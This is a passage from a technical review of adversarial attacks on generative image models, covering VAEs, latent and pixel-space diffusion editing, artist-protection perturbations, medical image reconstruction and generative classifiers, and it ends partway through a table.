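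For NVAE and DiffAE, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL only with attacks on the latent code, because the decoders take a lot of computation to run. For the other three models they also tried attacking the output, and GRILL's advantage on those models without the defence was at most 13 percent. GRILL was therefore compared with a weaker set of attacks on the two worst-conditioned models. This can matter a lot, as an attack on the output cut DRAW's score from 95 to 47. That attack sent its gradient through the decoder as well as the encoder, so fading gradients are unlikely to explain why the attack on the code failed.

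### What remains of the early robustness

Much of the apparent robustness of the more elaborate models came from weak attacks. DRAW is the clearest case, but NVAE and DiffAE were also more fragile than standard attacks on their codes had suggested. The defence based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo hid further damage, including damage to the β-VAE that standard attacks could find when the defence was absent. Gradient masking in the strict sense probably explains part of the results with the defence in place. Without the defence, a poor choice of what the attack should maximise would explain the results at least as well.

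Stronger attacks changed the results less for autoencoders than for defended classifiers, whose accuracy sometimes collapsed. Even when the damage doubles, an autoencoder's output still worsens gradually. GRILL also did little more damage than other attacks to the undefended β-VAE, which is closer than NVAE to the small VAEs of the early experiments. So far, then, stronger attacks have not overturned the finding that small VAEs degrade gradually and amplify changes only about twofold.

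A nearly invisible change to a face image can make a deep VAE such as NVAE reconstruct it with another face's broad features. None of the tests of the GRILL attack aimed at a chosen target, so they do not show how much closer a better attack could bring the reconstruction to a full copy of the other face.

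## Whether image generators and image reconstruction share the weakness

Many image generators contain an autoencoder, so they may share its weaknesses. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, compresses an image into a latent code, removes noise from the code and decodes the result. A pixel-space diffusion model removes noise from the pixels, so it has no encoder to attack.

For both designs, the evidence comes from photo editing and imitation of artists, tasks that give an attacker an image to tamper with. Crafted inputs can also mislead language models, but these models predict the next token given a context, which is a discriminative task in form.

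### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

A common editing procedure, SDEdit, mixes an image with random noise and lets the model remove the noise. For a pixel-space model, the mixture is

x_t = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε

where ε is random noise with standard deviation 1, and a smaller a gives a stronger edit. A latent model does the same to the image's code, giving a noisy code z_t.

An attack on the encoder alters the pixels so that the image's code moves towards the code of a target image, as in the attacks on stand-alone autoencoders. An attack on the denoiser tries to raise its training loss, the average squared error in predicting the noise:

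E‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖²

Here ε_θ(z_t, t) is the network's prediction at noise level t. In a latent model, a change to the pixels reaches the denoiser only through the encoder. An attack that targets the denoiser's loss may therefore succeed just by shifting the latent code the encoder produces.

*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to an image disrupt diffusion-based editing mostly by altering the code that the encoder passes to the denoiser. The largest change to the code was up to about ten times the largest change to the pixels, with both on a normalised scale. Decoding the altered code without any denoising produced a picture with much the same blur or coloured patterns as the edited image.

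They also simplified the attack. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is proportional to the average of

(ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε) · ∂ε_θ/∂z_t · ∂z_t/∂x

The middle factor describes how the denoiser responds to a change in the code. Leaving it out doubled the speed of the attack and halved its memory use without making it weaker. Lowering the denoiser's loss instead of raising it also spoiled the edits, by blurring them, which suggests that the denoiser's errors were not what ruined the picture.

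Finally, Xue and colleagues attacked the code directly, with a limit on the changes nearly ten times as large as the one for pixels, and the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. This doesn't show that the final picture would be intact, because a denoiser can correctly remove noise from a code that decodes to nonsense.

A small experiment in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect on the final image. It used DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model a new subject from a few images, and replaced the codes of those images with adversarial ones. The generated images hardly changed, apart from slight noise in one background.

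### Models without an encoder

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the attack on the denoiser's loss against both designs, then edited the altered images with SDEdit. They measured the quality of the edits with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which increases as a set of images becomes statistically less similar to a reference set. They also used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person and is 0 for identical images. The limits in the table are the largest permitted change to a pixel value.

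| Model | Design | FID, no attack | FID, limit 4/255 | FID, limit 16/255 | LPIPS, no attack | LPIPS, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

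DiT and Guided Diffusion are the most closely matched pair, since both were trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet photographs. FID is a rough measure when computed from a few hundred images, but the gap between the designs is very large and LPIPS also shows it. LPIPS rose slightly for two of the pixel-space models. Part of that rise may come from the perturbation surviving in the edited image, because Xue and Chen compared each edit with the clean original.

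The second stage of DeepFloyd IF is weaker evidence because it also receives a 64 by 64 pixel copy of the picture. Xue and Chen left that copy clean, so the model could have used it to recover the original.

They attribute the robustness of pixel-space models to training on many levels of noise. The noise that SDEdit adds does not hide the perturbation by itself. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that a change of 16/255 on the usual scale becomes 0.125, and let a be 0.5. For each pixel value, the noise is then eight times as large as the perturbation. But an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and a unit whose weights match the perturbation would add up all of them. Its response to the perturbation would be

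0.125 × √196,608 ≈ 55

times the standard deviation of its response to the noise. The perturbation is still easy to detect, so the denoiser must have learned either to ignore it or to remove it.

The boundary view predicts this result for a model trained on noisy images. The simplest version of the high-dimension view fits the result less well, since it predicts that both designs should be fragile. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the encoder of a latent model also has to compress the image, which would explain the fragility under the superposition view. Training the same encoder on noisy images would help to separate these explanations.

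### Whether the attacks had the right target

The loss might also have been a poor target for the attack, as the latent code was in attacks on DRAW. Xue and colleagues describe the gradient through the denoiser as weak and unstable. A robust denoiser could produce such a gradient, but so could gradient masking. Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks, including one that follows the gradient through the whole editing process, but neither spoiled the example images.

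Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, target the middle layers of the denoiser instead. They add noise to the clean and altered images, pass both through the denoiser, and push apart the activations in those layers. They report that this corrupts the edits made by pixel-space models, including DeepFloyd IF.

Their attack also limits changes by keeping the altered image similar to the original according to the features of another network, rather than by capping the change to each pixel. It searches over the codes of a separate autoencoder, which makes the changes look more natural. These changes can be larger in pixel terms than those Xue and Chen allowed. Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models resist pixel-level attacks but not perceptual-level ones. Their experiment does not overturn the finding that latent models are much easier to disturb within the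 same pixel limit.

Internal activations also made a better target in a latent model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*. Targeting the denoiser's residual blocks raised the FID to 206.3, compared with 172.5 for targeting the encoder. This shows that shifting the code as far as possible is not the most damaging attack. It is not evidence that the denoiser is fragile by itself, because the perturbation still had to pass through the encoder.

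Some newer latent models resist the standard attack too, so a latent design does not by itself make a model vulnerable to every attack. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) tested Flux-Kontext, an editor that receives the source photograph as context while it generates a new image. The standard attack, which raises the training loss, caused only mild blur and lighting changes, and the person's face stayed recognisable. Intervening in the attention layers, which carry information from the photograph to the new image, did break the link between the two.

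*DIA* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier attacks for not matching the sequence of steps a model takes during editing. It targets a deterministic method that computes the starting noise from the image instead of drawing it at random, and reports stronger disruption across several editing methods.

### Perturbations that protect images

Artists use these attacks as a defence, adding a perturbation to their work before posting it online in the hope of stopping others from editing it or training a model to imitate its style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two most popular tools, Glaze and Mist, target the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser. PhotoGuard, which is meant to prevent editing, has a version for each.

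Someone who wants to imitate an artist usually fine-tunes a model on a few of the artist's images. Glaze and Mist alter those images so that their codes decode to a different style, and the model learns that style instead. But the imitator can process the images first or use different training software, and the artist can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

Hönig and colleagues tested how well the protection works against a forger who tries to get around it. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 images by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected images. They then generated pictures for ten prompts per artist. For each prompt, five online annotators compared a picture made from protected art with one made from unprotected art. Annotators would prefer the picture made from protected art half the time if the protection had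 no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

The most effective way around the protection was to add random noise to the protected images and then run them through an upscaler, a model that increases image resolution, which had been trained on noisy images. This method had a median success rate above 40 percent against all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), so it did not depend on the model already knowing the artist's style. A more complicated method that needs access to the model's weights offered no significant advantage.

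Glaze often failed even when the forger did not try to remove it. Annotators preferred the picture made from Glaze-protected art 30 percent of the time, although the original evaluation of Glaze implies a rate of at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software.

When the best of four methods was chosen for each picture, the forger did better than with unprotected art, but that comparison favours the forger, who gets four attempts against one. The annotators were also not artists, and artists might have noticed differences that they missed. Protection varied widely between artists, and an artist has no way to check in advance how well it will work.

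Adding noise and then upscaling probably works because a model trained on noisy images removes the perturbation along with the noise. Xue and Chen used pixel-space models in the same way, adding a little noise to a protected image and then removing it. Protecting images with AdvDM, which attacks the denoiser's loss, raised the FID of the edits from 166 to 297. Cleaning the images with DeepFloyd IF first brought it back to 161, but cleaning them with a latent model left it at 300, presumably because the latent model's encoder encodes the image incorrectly before any cleaning begins.

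Hönig and colleagues weakened the protections by cleaning images with Stable Diffusion XL, a latent model, but the perturbations may have transferred poorly to its encoder. Removing a perturbation made for a different model is generally easier than withstanding one made for the model doing the cleaning, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than Xue and Chen's direct attacks.

Version 2.0 of the protection tool Glaze still failed against the methods that Hönig and colleagues used, and its makers released version 2.1 to counter them. Images that artists treated with earlier versions and posted remain exposed.

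*DCT-Shield* (2025) explains that larger pixel changes can help a protection survive JPEG compression, but they leave the image visibly noisy. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that some perturbations can even help the editor by making the edited image follow the user's prompt more closely.

*VOID* (2026) reports more durable protection, which works partly by increasing the variance of the encoder's codes. Its test includes an adaptive adversary who retrains the encoder, decoder and denoiser to reproduce the protected image. This retraining needs about 79 GB of memory on a specialised processor, and the retrained model still produced severely blurred pictures. The test is demanding, but the protection's developers ran it. An adversary who cleaned the image with a pixel-space model would not have to repair the encoder.

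### Rebuilding medical images

A medical scanner produces measurements from which software has to compute an image. An MRI scanner measures components of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, and a CT scanner measures totals along lines through the body. To shorten the scan or reduce the radiation dose, the scanner can take fewer measurements than the image has pixels:

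y = Ax

Here x is the image, y the measurements, and A a matrix with fewer rows than columns. Many images fit the same measurements, so reconstruction also requires information about what scans normally look like. Classical methods assume that an image is sparse, meaning that a few simple components describe it well. A neural network f learns from examples to turn y back into x.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for a small change r to the image that greatly changes the reconstruction:

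‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ is large, while ‖r‖ is small

They tested six networks in three ways. They searched for tiny perturbations, and they added small, clearly visible details, such as letters and playing-card symbols, to check whether these survived reconstruction. They also gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the image. The table shows their results for each network.

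| Network | Scan and share of measurements | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33 percent | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60 percent | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Cannot be varied |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 percent | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No better |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Moderate instability | – | Worse |
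| DAGAN | MRI, 20 percent | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | Lost | Worse |

Some perturbations were almost invisible yet made the reconstruction unrecognisable. Smaller ones may be more dangerous, because their artefacts looked like plausible anatomy. None of these networks assigns a label, so sharp failures do not require a decision boundary. Antun and colleagues found the instability paradoxical because stable and accurate reconstruction methods already exist, whereas a classifier has to change its answer abruptly somewhere.

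Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, found instead that networks can be about as robust as classical methods.

Part of the disagreement is over how to compare neural networks with classical methods. Antun and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool a particular network, then showed that the same perturbation left a classical method unaffected. This tested whether the perturbation transfers, and one designed for the classical method might have done more damage to it. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* summarises work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that a classical method based on sparsity is also sensitive to small perturbations, and that the networks were more robust.

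The required accuracy matters as well. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, p and q, and the scanner measures only

y = p + 0.01·q

The images (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the measurements 1 and 1.01. Any method that reconstructs both exactly, whether or not it uses a neural network, turns a change of 0.01 in the measurement into a change of 1 in the image. A method that amplifies changes at most tenfold can separate the two reconstructions by at most 0.1, so it loses at least nine tenths of the detail. Classical methods avoid this trade-off only to the extent that their assumptions about images rule out one of the two.

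This trade-off would explain a pattern that Antun and colleagues observed: networks that are very stable in one of the first two tests tend to be very unstable in the other. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP, for example, preserved small details but amplified tiny perturbations. The trade-off would also explain how both sides of the dispute could be right. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) notes that networks often fail to produce highly accurate solutions when there is even a little noise, but shows that when the noise is stronger, they can produce solutions that are very robust relative to the noise level.

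Noise during training may be another difference, since it seems to help diffusion models a lot. But AUTOMAP was trained on measurements with added noise and was still unstable, so noise in training does not guarantee robustness. Diffusion models may benefit more because they are trained on many noise levels, including very high ones.

Patient movement or faulty equipment can disturb a scanner's measurements, so instability matters even without an attack. Antun and colleagues accept that harmful disturbances may be rare in practice, and say that only large statistical tests of each network could settle this. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 review, says that no method can be perfectly accurate and stable while never inventing details. It adds that the risk of invented details grows with fewer measurements, and recommends similar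 caution with learned and conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

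## Whether classifiers built from generative models resist attack

Generative models can also be used as classifiers. Li and colleagues expected such classifiers to resist attack, because an adversarial example off the data manifold should have low probability under both the wrong class and the right one. The small-variance example gives reason to doubt this, because even a perfect generative model had the same fragile boundary as the best ordinary classifier in that case.

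### Picking the class that makes the image most probable

Bayes' rule turns a model of the data into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y)·p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every class, and so is p(y) if all classes are equally common. The classifier therefore computes log p(x|y) for each class and picks the class with the highest value. These log-probabilities act as logits, and the boundary between cats and dogs is the set of images where

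log p(x|cat) = log p(x|dog)

A generative classifier thus has a decision boundary like any other, and an attacker can search for its nearest point by following gradients.

Neither a VAE nor a diffusion model can compute log p(x|y) exactly. A VAE can use its lower bound instead, with the label as an extra input. Li and colleagues used a closer estimate, which draws K codes z_k from the encoder and takes the logarithm of the average of

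p(x, z_k, y) / q(z_k|x, y)

For a diffusion model, the stand-in is the denoising error, with the label y as an extra input to the network. Up to a constant that hardly matters,

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[w_t·‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²]

where w_t is a weight for each noise level t. The right label should help the network to predict the noise, so the classifier picks the label with the smallest average error. Suppose the weighted error for a photograph is 1,000 with the label "cat" and 1,004 with "dog". The gap is 4, which gives "cat" a probability of 98 percent, as in the earlier example with logits of 7 and 3. To change the label, an attacker has to shift the difference between the two errors by 4, which is 0.4 percent of either one.

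### Early results on digits

The first encouraging results came on MNIST, from a VAE-based classifier that Schott and colleagues published in 2018. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the state of the art in robust digit classification and as proof that generative classifiers can be very robust. It was also very slow. According to Li and colleagues, it needs thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for each pair of image and class.

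Li and colleagues compared several VAE classifiers that differ in how the image, the code and the label depend on one another. The most robust was a bottleneck design, in which the code generates the image and the label separately. All the models were more than 98 percent accurate on clean digits. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the bottleneck model's accuracy fell to 30.78 percent under a standard many-step attack and to 4.97 percent under a version with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The three other generative designs fell below 10 percent under both attacks. A change of 0.3 is large, and two of the discriminative VAE classifiers failed at 0.2 against a one-step attack.

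Colour photographs were harder to classify. Two of the generative designs were less than 50 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Li and colleagues reduced the task to telling airplanes from frogs. They attacked 1,577 images that every model had classified correctly. With changes of up to 0.1, the bottleneck model still classified 65.63 percent of them correctly under the standard attack and 37.60 percent under the momentum version.

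To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues tried attacks that do not use the model's own gradients. One estimated the gradient numerically from the model's scores. On MNIST, the bottleneck model was 79.0 percent accurate under this attack, compared with 29.7 percent under an attack with exact gradients. Attacks transferred from other networks also did less damage. They concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. But this reasoning works only if the alternative attacks are strong, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

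An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any digit into the same uniform grey, after which no classifier can do better than guess. A good attack of this size should therefore reduce accuracy to almost zero. The published attacks of this size did not reach zero, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* took this as evidence that they were too weak.

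### Attacking the term that decides the label

The same work examined each of the four terms that make up the bottleneck model's score for a class. The first measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image, and the second measures how well another decoder predicts the label from the code. The other two measure the code's probability under the prior and under the encoder. Only the label-prediction term varied much from class to class.

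After a few thousand random perturbations per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50 percent. The perturbations themselves contributed little to the drop, because the model estimates its scores from only ten random codes and misclassifies an unaltered digit 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the model got it wrong.

To find perturbations that work more reliably, the attack used only one of the four terms, the label error for the true class, and raised its average over 100 codes. This reduced accuracy to below 5 percent on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

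Li and colleagues also added a detector that rejects images with unusual class probabilities, and their own attack on the classifier and detector together failed. Although the new attack did not target the detector, it evaded it 80 percent of the time on MNIST and 90 percent on CIFAR-10. A further version succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model took its input from a middle layer of VGG, an ordinary image classifier, rather than from pixels, so the attacker altered the image until its VGG features matched those of an image from another class. On MNIST, a combined attack also succeeded every time once the random codes were fixed.

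These attacks refute the claim that the models were robust, but they are weaker evidence about generative classification in general, because the part that decided the label was not really generative. In the bottleneck design, the label decoder is a classifier that takes the code as input, and on CIFAR-10 the whole model also depended on features from an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues' model has no such label decoder, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves open whether the attacks carry over to that model.

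### How little the label is worth

Fetaya and colleagues explain why a generative model might leave so little of the decision to p(x|y). The cost that likelihood training minimises splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

If a model ignores the labels and gives each of ten classes the same probability, the second part takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. At 3 bits per value, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values takes about 9,200 bits. Learning every class perfectly would therefore shorten the total by at most 0.04 percent, and a slightly better model of fur or sky would shorten it by more.

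Fetaya and colleagues tested this with normalising flows, invertible networks that compute log p(x|y) exactly, with no error from a lower bound. A flow trained only for likelihood was 56.8 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and used 3.47 bits per pixel value. When they divided the image term in the loss by the number of pixel values, which gives the label far more weight, accuracy rose to 83.2 percent, but the flow used 3.54 bits per value. The extra 0.07 bits per value add up to about 215 bits per image, many times the information in the label.

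A model that classifies an image correctly can still assign almost as high a log-probability to the image paired with a wrong label. For the correct class to have a probability of 99.999 percent, its log-probability has to exceed the others by about 14 nats, or 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, which is the value in base-ten logarithms.) That is tiny compared with the number of bits needed to encode an image, which varies a great deal from one photograph to the next. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" therefore does not stand out as improbable.

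The same imbalance appeared later in a diffusion model. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed the last layer of a diffusion network so that it predicted the noise for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. The new network generated images as well as the original (FID scores of 3.14 and 3.13), and their training losses were almost identical. But as a classifier it was only 60 percent accurate, compared with 93.55 percent for the original, and its noise predictions for different classes were nearly the same. Likelihood training can therefore produce either a good classifier or a poor one, and details of the architecture can determine which.

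### Likelihood as a detector of attacks

A generative classifier could still be useful if it recognised attacked images as improbable and refused to label them. Li and colleagues tested this against attackers who did not know there was a detector, using a threshold that rejected 5 percent of clean training images. The detector caught attacks with changes of 0.3 or more on MNIST, but missed visible changes of 0.1 on images of airplanes and frogs.

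Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect model of the data can't guarantee detection. A numerical version of their counterexample has two classes, A and B, in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01, and one in a million of its points lies inside radius 1. One in a billion of B's points lies inside radius 1, and the rest lie between radius 2 and 3. A point inside radius 1 therefore belongs to A with odds of 1,000 to 1.

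Now suppose a model describes B exactly but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. In so many dimensions, almost all of that ball's volume is in the shell, so the model places only about five in 100 trillion of A's points inside radius 1. It therefore assigns any point there to B, with odds of about 19,000 to 1. The model misplaces only one in a million of A's points, so its likelihood is almost perfect. Yet an attacker can make the model confidently classify nearly any point of A as B by moving it inwards by at most 0.01. A check on p(x) accepts the moved point, because the model's density is higher inside radius 1 than in the shell.

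The counterexample rules out a general guarantee but does not show that real models fail this way. To test real models, Fetaya and colleagues attacked their flows with two methods. The first was a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change. The second, the boundary attack, uses no gradients and instead starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. They ran each attack against the classifier alone and against the classifier together with a likelihood detector. The table shows how often the flow with the reweighted label gave a wrong answer that the detector did not flag. The length of the change was limited to 1.5 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10.

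| Attack | MNIST, aimed at classifier | MNIST, aimed at both | CIFAR-10, aimed at classifier | CIFAR-10, aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0 percent | 17 percent | 0 percent | 6 percent |
| Boundary attack | 43 percent | 0 percent | 67 percent | 100 percent |

On CIFAR-10, the generative classifier was no longer robust at all. Even with its detector switched on, it failed on every image within a distance of 0.13. That is no improvement on an ordinary network, for which Paiton and colleagues had found a boundary within 0.1 of only about half the images.

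Fetaya and colleagues describe the flow as robust on MNIST, but their table contradicts this. The boundary attack produced undetected errors on 43 percent of the digits when it ignored the detector. It produced none when it also targeted the detector, but only because the second search got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image, and by that standard at least 43 percent of the digits were vulnerable.

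The datasets do still differ, and an experiment on blended images helps explain why. Fetaya and colleagues mixed pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. For digits, the blends were much less probable than real images, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5 percent of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the original photographs. An attacker could therefore gradually change an image of a dog into one of a cat without producing an improbable image along the way.

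To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The digits were still easy to classify, with 98 percent accuracy, but the images took 4.58 bits per value to encode instead of 1.10. Blends of these images were as probable under the model as real ones, just as for CIFAR-10. A background unrelated to the class can therefore outweigh the part of the likelihood that depends on the class. They did not repeat the attacks on these images, so the blends are the only evidence here linking background to fragility.

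### Classifying by denoising error

Diffusion models made generative classifiers worth trying again. To label an image, Chen and colleagues add noise at each of many levels, measure how well the network predicts the noise under each possible label, and pick the label with the smallest average error. One random draw of noise per level was enough. With K classes and T noise levels, this takes K × T passes through the network, or about 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card. A modified network that handles all classes at once needs only T passes. Its accuracy was poor until Chen and colleagues trained it to copy the original network's predictions for every class.

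Before classifying an image, their full method adjusts it five times to lower the denoising error computed without a label. This should make the image more probable, and it may change each pixel by at most 8/255. A larger limit could turn the image into a member of another class. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10. The attacks came from AutoAttack, except for longer attacks on DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

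| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 per pixel | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained on per-pixel changes | 93.36 percent | 70.90 percent | 69.73 percent | 0.01 |
| Adversarially trained on changes of limited length | 95.90 percent | 53.32 percent | 84.77 percent | 0.01 |
| DiffPure with an ordinary classifier | 90.97 percent | 44.53 percent | 72.65 percent | 0.60 |
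| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90 percent | 8.20 percent | 26.37 percent | 0.01 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 percent | 35.94 percent | 76.95 percent | 9.76 |
| Image adjustment with an ordinary classifier | 87.89 percent | 71.68 percent | 75.00 percent | 0.10 |
| Diffusion classifier with image adjustment | 89.85 percent | 75.67 percent | 82.03 percent | 1.43 |

The diffusion classifier alone is the cleanest test of the idea, because standard attacks can follow its exact gradients. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, its robust accuracy was 35.94 percent, far higher than JEM's but only about half that of the adversarially trained network. It did much better against changes of length 0.5, although a network trained for such changes was better still. Even 35.94 percent is a large gain for a model trained without adversarial examples, because ordinary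 training leaves a classifier with almost no robust accuracy at either size.

With the adjustment step, the diffusion classifier scores 4.77 points higher than the adversarially trained network at 8/255, a lead of about 24 images in a test of 512. That network dates from 2023, and newer adversarially trained networks could be stronger. Its training also used a diffusion model, to generate extra images.

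The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (53.12 percent compared with 42.67 percent), but that test used only 128 images. On nine broad classes from ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the lead was four or five images out of 256.

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that a perfect diffusion model would be completely robust. They derive the best possible noise predictor for a finite set of images, and show that a classifier built from it compares the input with a weighted average of the stored images in each class. This classifier kept 100 percent accuracy under attack, but the stored set included the test images with their correct labels. An image altered by 8/255 per pixel presumably remains much closer to its own original than to any image of another class, so the classifier only had to look up a known answer. The result is therefore little evidence of robustness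 on new photographs.

### How much the attacks could miss

The adjustment accounts for more than half of the final robust accuracy and is the hardest part to attack. An exact gradient through it requires second derivatives of the denoising error, which take so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute them only for a version with one adjustment step. To attack the full version, which has five, they computed gradients as if the adjustment left the image unchanged. On the one-step version, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 69.53 percent with the exact gradient and 69.92 percent with this approximation. The approximation therefore works well for one step, but its error could grow over five.

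Another concern is that each adjustment step picks one noise level at random. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all levels instead, which gives the same adjustment on average, the robust accuracy of the step combined with an ordinary classifier fell from 71.68 to 2.34 percent. They say that the randomness smooths the classifier's response and that they allowed for it in the attack. A sceptic would suspect that the randomness mostly interferes with the attack.

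The diffusion classifier depends much less on this trick. With the original, slower network, averaging over all levels reduced its robust accuracy only from 80.07 to 73.24 percent. Its gradients also changed little between random draws. On 64 images, averaging the gradient over five or ten draws made the attack no more effective than using one.

Some of the other attacks were probably too weak to count as evidence. In one, the attacker lowered the overall denoising error while changing the label, so that the adjustment step would leave the image alone. Chen and colleagues tried three weights for the denoising error and counted a success if any of them worked. One weight was zero, which makes it an ordinary attack, so the three together should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the standard attack. But accuracy was 77.54 percent, compared with 75.67 percent under the standard attack.

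An attack designed to match the class scores of an image from another class left accuracy at 90.04 percent, slightly above the accuracy on clean images. A similar attack had broken the VAE classifiers of Li and colleagues. The first attack's failure could reflect either robustness or a failed search, since matching another image's scores is also hard on adversarially trained networks, which are robust. The claim that the method resists unfamiliar attacks rests partly on a third attack, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values. This attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks to about 5 percent or less but left the diffusion classifier at 93.55 percent, exactly its clean accuracy. That result has the same two possible explanations.

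Stronger attacks could lower the robust accuracy reported for the diffusion classifier with adjustment, as they did for DiffPure. DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 71.29 percent, but it scored 53.52 percent under the evaluation that Chen and colleagues used for their own method, and 44.53 percent under a longer attack with exact gradients. Much of DiffPure's weakness came from the ordinary classifier behind it, however. When Chen and colleagues replaced that classifier with the diffusion classifier, robust accuracy rose from 53.52 to 69.92 percent under the same evaluation.

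The best evidence that the attacks work on such models comes from a network that Chen and colleagues trained to classify directly. They took the modified diffusion network and replaced its denoising loss with the usual classification loss. It reached 82.48 percent accuracy on clean test images, but the attacks reduced this to 0 percent. Changing the loss removed all the robustness, even though the network still took noisy images as input and compared errors across labels, so neither the randomness nor the form of the score was enough to stop the attacks.

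A robustness certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the label, whatever the attack. Chen and colleagues later published such proofs for diffusion classifiers, and *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes that work as a substantial improvement in certified robustness. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate for one version of a classifier does not automatically extend to another version with an extra adjustment step.

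### Denoising or the generative objective

The failed training run doesn't show which part of the denoising loss matters. A diffusion model learns the distribution of the data, but it also learns to recover images from noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that denoising is what matters, because a network must learn features that survive noise to denoise images, but not to classify them. The boundary view leads to the same prediction, since noisy training images constrain the directions that clean ones leave untrained. If this is right, it would also explain why flows and VAEs trained on clean images did so much worse.

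But learning to denoise is not enough to make a classifier robust. Chen and colleagues' table of earlier generative classifiers includes one built from a score-based model, which is closely related to a diffusion model and also learns from noisy images. This classifier was 95.04 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0 percent accurate under attack. It computes log p(x|y) by integrating along a path from the image to noise, instead of averaging denoising errors over random noise, so the averaging may matter as much as the training.

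Another result fits this reading. When Chen and colleagues used fewer noise levels to compute the error, clean accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy dropped considerably. They attribute the drop to a poorer estimate of the likelihood, but less smoothing could equally explain it.

Chen, Inouye and Gao built a classifier from a visual autoregressive model, a generative model that is not trained to denoise. The model converts an image into discrete tokens at several scales and predicts the finer tokens from the coarser ones, so it can compute the likelihood of the tokens in a single pass for each class. They compared it with a diffusion classifier and ordinary networks, all trained on ImageNet, using subsets of 100 classes. The sketches in the table are drawings of the same kinds of object and were not altered to fool a classifier.

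| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
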